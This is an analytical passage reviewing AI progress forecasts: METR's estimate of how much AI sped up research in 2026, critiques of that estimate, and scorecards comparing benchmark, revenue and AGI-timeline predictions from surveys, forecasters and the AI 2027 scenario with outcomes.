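Toby Ord, who had earlier questioned the returns to reinforcement learning, made the strongest objection to the twofold figure. Anthropic trained Mythos with a much larger run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Adjusted for that gain, the benchmark scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, 80,000 Hours reports.

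METR's finding that training computation had not grown faster overall does not fully answer this. A company can increase computation at a steady average rate but in a few large steps, and a period that contains one will look unusually fast. Forecasters had faced the same difficulty with o3.

Mowshowitz points out that the scores of unreleased models kept rising quickly after Mythos. This makes it harder to argue that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change, as someone could with only the public models. Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR did not mainly rely on the benchmark trend. The redacted evidence had made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously, although outsiders cannot judge how much it should have.

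METR also found a smaller acceleration, 1.4 times, when it included every developer's models, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Anthropic's acceleration might have been larger because it was catching up after earlier scores that understated its ability, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it. METR warned, however, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

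Applying METR's 80% to Ord's figure gives an acceleration due to AI of about 1.3 times, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. If the acceleration was 1.3 times rather than 1.7, November's report would have been a modest surprise, and the AI Futures Project's August dates would need much less revision.

### Messier work and the risk of overreaction

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check. Ramez Naam had argued that such tasks overstate what AI can do in real work, and in September he judged that OpenAI's results on its own research tasks were flat. But the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

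The absolute success rate still supports Naam's point. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of about three hours or less on that work, whereas Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on METR's suite months earlier. The comparison is rough because the companies and tasks differ, but closing a fivefold gap would take more than two doublings of the time horizon. Naam's point matters more for when AI will replace researchers than for whether it already helps them, because an assistant can be very useful while failing at half its tasks.

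Checkable tests can also miss progress. METR noted that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks had not been rising much faster even as AI began to solve famous open problems.

Mowshowitz thought people were right to move their dates earlier, but worried that some were going "too far too fast" by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would have been surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along.

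His more technical reason for caution was that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates make large differences to the date. By the AI Futures Project's figures, AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November as it would have been without AI. The gain therefore grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, progress would be eight times as fast in another 11 months. If the true figure for May was 1.4, the gain doubled only every 7.4 months, and reaching eight times would take about two years. Nobody measured the speedups precisely enough to choose between these two cases.

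### Was it reinforcement learning?

METR attributes the 2026 acceleration to AI helping researchers find improvements faster, whether those are to pretraining, reinforcement learning or the software around a model. This differs from the hope after o1 and o3 that companies could get rapid gains by spending far more computation on reinforcement learning. *AI 2027* had relied on AI speeding up research, but the AI Futures Project weakened this effect in its December 2025 model, which helped push its dates later. The project's dates moved earlier in November 2026 mainly because METR found evidence that the effect was stronger than the new model assumed.

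Progress could therefore continue even if Ord's calculations about the cost of reinforcement learning are right. He assumes that a company's methods stay the same, but researchers with good AI assistants may find better ones.

Reinforcement learning still contributed to the earlier dates. Companies used it to train the coding agents that now help with research, so without it this feedback might have started later. The fast growth of time horizons that moved dates in April fits the idea that scaling up reinforcement learning was still improving models.

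Pretraining is another possible cause. In August, Lifland and colleagues mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that Greenblatt had discussed, meaning unrealised gains from pretraining that might speed up progress in 2026. The size of Mythos's training run fits that rumour. METR saw Anthropic's separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would show how much each contributed, but the public report describes them only in outline.

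## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2047. But many people who gave such dates also forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and other events for 2025 and 2026, and most of those results are now known.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the organisers' interim report, reports 421 respondents, who could skip questions. After 2025 ended, Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

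Most respondents heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% reported some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A few respondents were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

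| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-style mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

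The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two benchmarks. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it had recorded the outcome as 66.3% at the time.

The combined FrontierMath forecast landed near the outcome because it mixed two groups that erred in opposite directions, so it makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3 beat their 2025 forecast before the end of 2024. The median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. Epoch's reviewer also admitted to reading too much into o3, having expected in May 2025 that scores would clearly pass 50% by December.

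Some of the other forecasts that missed started from the wrong score. The organisers gave 35% as the best Cybench score because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers don't count o3's 71.7% because it was the best result from five attempts at each problem. The best score they counted that December was 62%, so anyone who extrapolated from o3 started almost ten points too high.

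Respondents did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's $4.7 billion baseline was out of date because it used an OpenAI figure from August. Epoch put the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from that figure, while many respondents expected it to double or triple. Tripling from Epoch's figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

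About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, which is about what good forecasters should achieve. On revenue, only 58% did.

### Why dates moved later anyway

These results make it seem odd that in 2025 people moved their AGI forecasts to later dates. If AI progressed about as fast as they expected, their forecasts should have stayed the same.

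Epoch's explanation is that people may expect AGI late either because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly or because they think high scores don't bring AGI much closer. Epoch considers this a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. Erdil could have predicted every score in the table correctly without changing his AGI forecast.

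The survey gives some support to this. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

In Lifland's "benchmarks and gaps" model, the forecast date can slip even if benchmark scores rise on schedule. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human expert level on RE-Bench and was on course for the score of 1.5 that the model projected for 2026. But Lifland had estimated that closing the gaps between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder would take about 43 months. If a forecaster with that estimate decided that the gaps would take 50% longer, the date would move back by almost two years, before accounting for any speed-up from AI. METR's finding that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers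 was relevant to the gaps but did not affect RE-Bench scores.

The people who moved their dates had also often expected more progress than the survey's median respondent. Greenblatt, for example, had thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by August 2025. The survey closed before METR published its time-horizon study, so it has no forecast to compare with his.

Revenue fits the pessimistic reading less well. If models had improved on tests without becoming more useful, customers should have been slow to pay for them. Epoch's writer largely agreed with Patel that usefulness had lagged behind test scores, but counted revenue as a possible exception.

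### Todd's scores for 2026

In October 2026 Todd compared how well more groups' forecasts had held up over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Many of the forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. All of these are for the end of 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult competitive programming problems.

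| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd 23%, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most of the panel 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

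AI passed Todd's two benchmark forecasts a year early, and most of the panel had expected even slower progress. The September FrontierMath score reached the 97% he had forecast for 2030, more than three years early. The panel's forecasts for the wider economy have held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he wasn't sure which trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast one and the slow one. He also underestimated how quickly steady progress can raise a low score. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and another doubling would later take it from 10% to 20%. Someone who saw only a two-point gain would expect 12%.

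Todd was scoring his own forecasts, so he had an interest in the result. Critics had accused his 2025 article of repeating the hype of AI company leaders, and he now concluded that it had been too cautious. He did report some embarrassing misses, including a forecast that AI had a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed its AI had done so in September.

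He also scored the forecasts in October 2026, which makes forecasters look more cautious than they were, because he could already show that a forecast for December was too low but not yet that it was too high. Of his own forecasts, he thought only the one for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, might turn out too high.

Todd is also generous to the company leaders. He says it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months, which is up to three times as long.

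According to Redwood Research, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by around March 2026. Greenblatt judged that the 90% forecast had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, as saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic, Amodei's company. But Anthropic later put Claude's share of the code it merged in May 2026, eight months after Amodei's deadline, at just over 80%.

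Greenblatt also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor thing to forecast. In late 2025 Claude was probably writing most of the code Anthropic kept, yet staff said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

Greenblatt was cautious about AGI by early 2027 partly because METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached both in spring 2026. Amodei had expected too much progress within a few months, but over a year, progress was faster than the trend Greenblatt cited against him.

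### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* partly so that it could later compare the scenario with real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group estimated how fast each measure was moving relative to the scenario. For example, a measure that took ten months to make the progress it made in six months of the scenario would be moving at 60% of the scenario's pace.

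| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall pace was about 65%. The group averaged the predictions within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaged the categories. The mean of the 15 individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. The group rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered a less important sign of progress. That choice was reasonable, but it lowered the result by 10 to 20 points.

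The result for the time horizon depended even more on the method. METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the group's originally published curve, which contained an error.

To turn a grade into a date, the group stretched the rest of the story:

real months since April 2025 = months in the scenario ÷ pace.

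In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Holding the pace constant gives these dates:

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

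In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may be because it stopped grading its old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench Verified had been a clear miss. Revenue had also kept growing. Todd notes that the story had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

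The group still found large errors. The worst was its forecast of how much the public would worry about AI, though it suspected it had picked a poor survey to measure this. It also counted the section on China as a miss, because the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story.

### The low grade for research uplift

In February the measure furthest behind was research uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. A writer on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this was the most important part of the forecast and that its grade was only 17%. The writer argued that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and datacentre construction.

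Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that readers could easily misunderstand the 17%. The AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025. It said it had set the original figure before METR published its trial of experienced programmers.

Suppose the story has AI making research 1.3 times as fast at the start and 1.5 times as fast ten months later, while the real speedup goes from 1.1 to 1.3 over the same period. The uplift has grown by as much as predicted, but its pace by this method is zero because it has only just reached the story's starting point. The reply is fair about the rate of growth, but the critic still had a point, because the level of the uplift determines how much faster research goes, and that level was well below what the story assumed.

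Nine months later, this was the measure on which events seemed to have moved ahead of the story, by five months according to Lifland and colleagues. Both grades depend on estimates of uplift, which nobody can observe directly, so they are less reliable than the grades for revenue.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), which also checked the early predictions but came from outside the group, found that the benchmark scores forecast for August 2025 had nearly been reached by late September. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted. The model got that 82% by making several attempts in parallel and choosing among them.

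Commenters were less impressed. One pointed out that a month's delay on a forecast made four months earlier means progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted. Another estimated that recent growth on SWE-bench Verified was more than 60% slower, and noted that the post compared scores from two versions of OSWorld. A third thought that even a firm sceptic of *AI 2027* would have made similar forecasts for mid-2025.

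### From one-year forecasts to AGI dates

That last objection applies to most of the evidence in this section. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which life goes on fairly normally until early 2027 and a second in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first story right doesn't make the second one true. The blog post's writer similarly argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something slower and more complicated won't disagree much about events until very capable AI exists.

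Lifland thought this went too far. He expected plenty of evidence to appear before then, though he said it would need careful interpretation. Uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, is the obvious evidence to check because the two sides make different predictions about it. A large speedup while AI still needs human help would support *AI 2027* much more than high scores on mathematics tests would. Evidence from ordinary work matters for the same reason, and Naam argues that *AI 2027* has overestimated what AI can do in that work.

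The record is evidence against very late AGI dates that assume slow technical progress. Superforecasters and experts on the LEAP panel, who put AGI around 2050, had underestimated AI on short-range questions. Those who expected slow progress on FrontierMath should probably move their AGI dates earlier. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone like Erdil, who expects fast progress on tests and slow progress elsewhere.

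Hit rates are hard to compare between forecasters because anyone can raise theirs by making safer predictions. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, but the totals don't show how bold those forecasts were. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades Aschenbrenner's main predictions as three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade.

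Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is probably the first AGI date that anyone can properly score. The company meant AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In late 2025, Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. He proposed calling it false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't run AI research with almost no human help, do most remote research work in other fields, or take over the great majority of remote office jobs.
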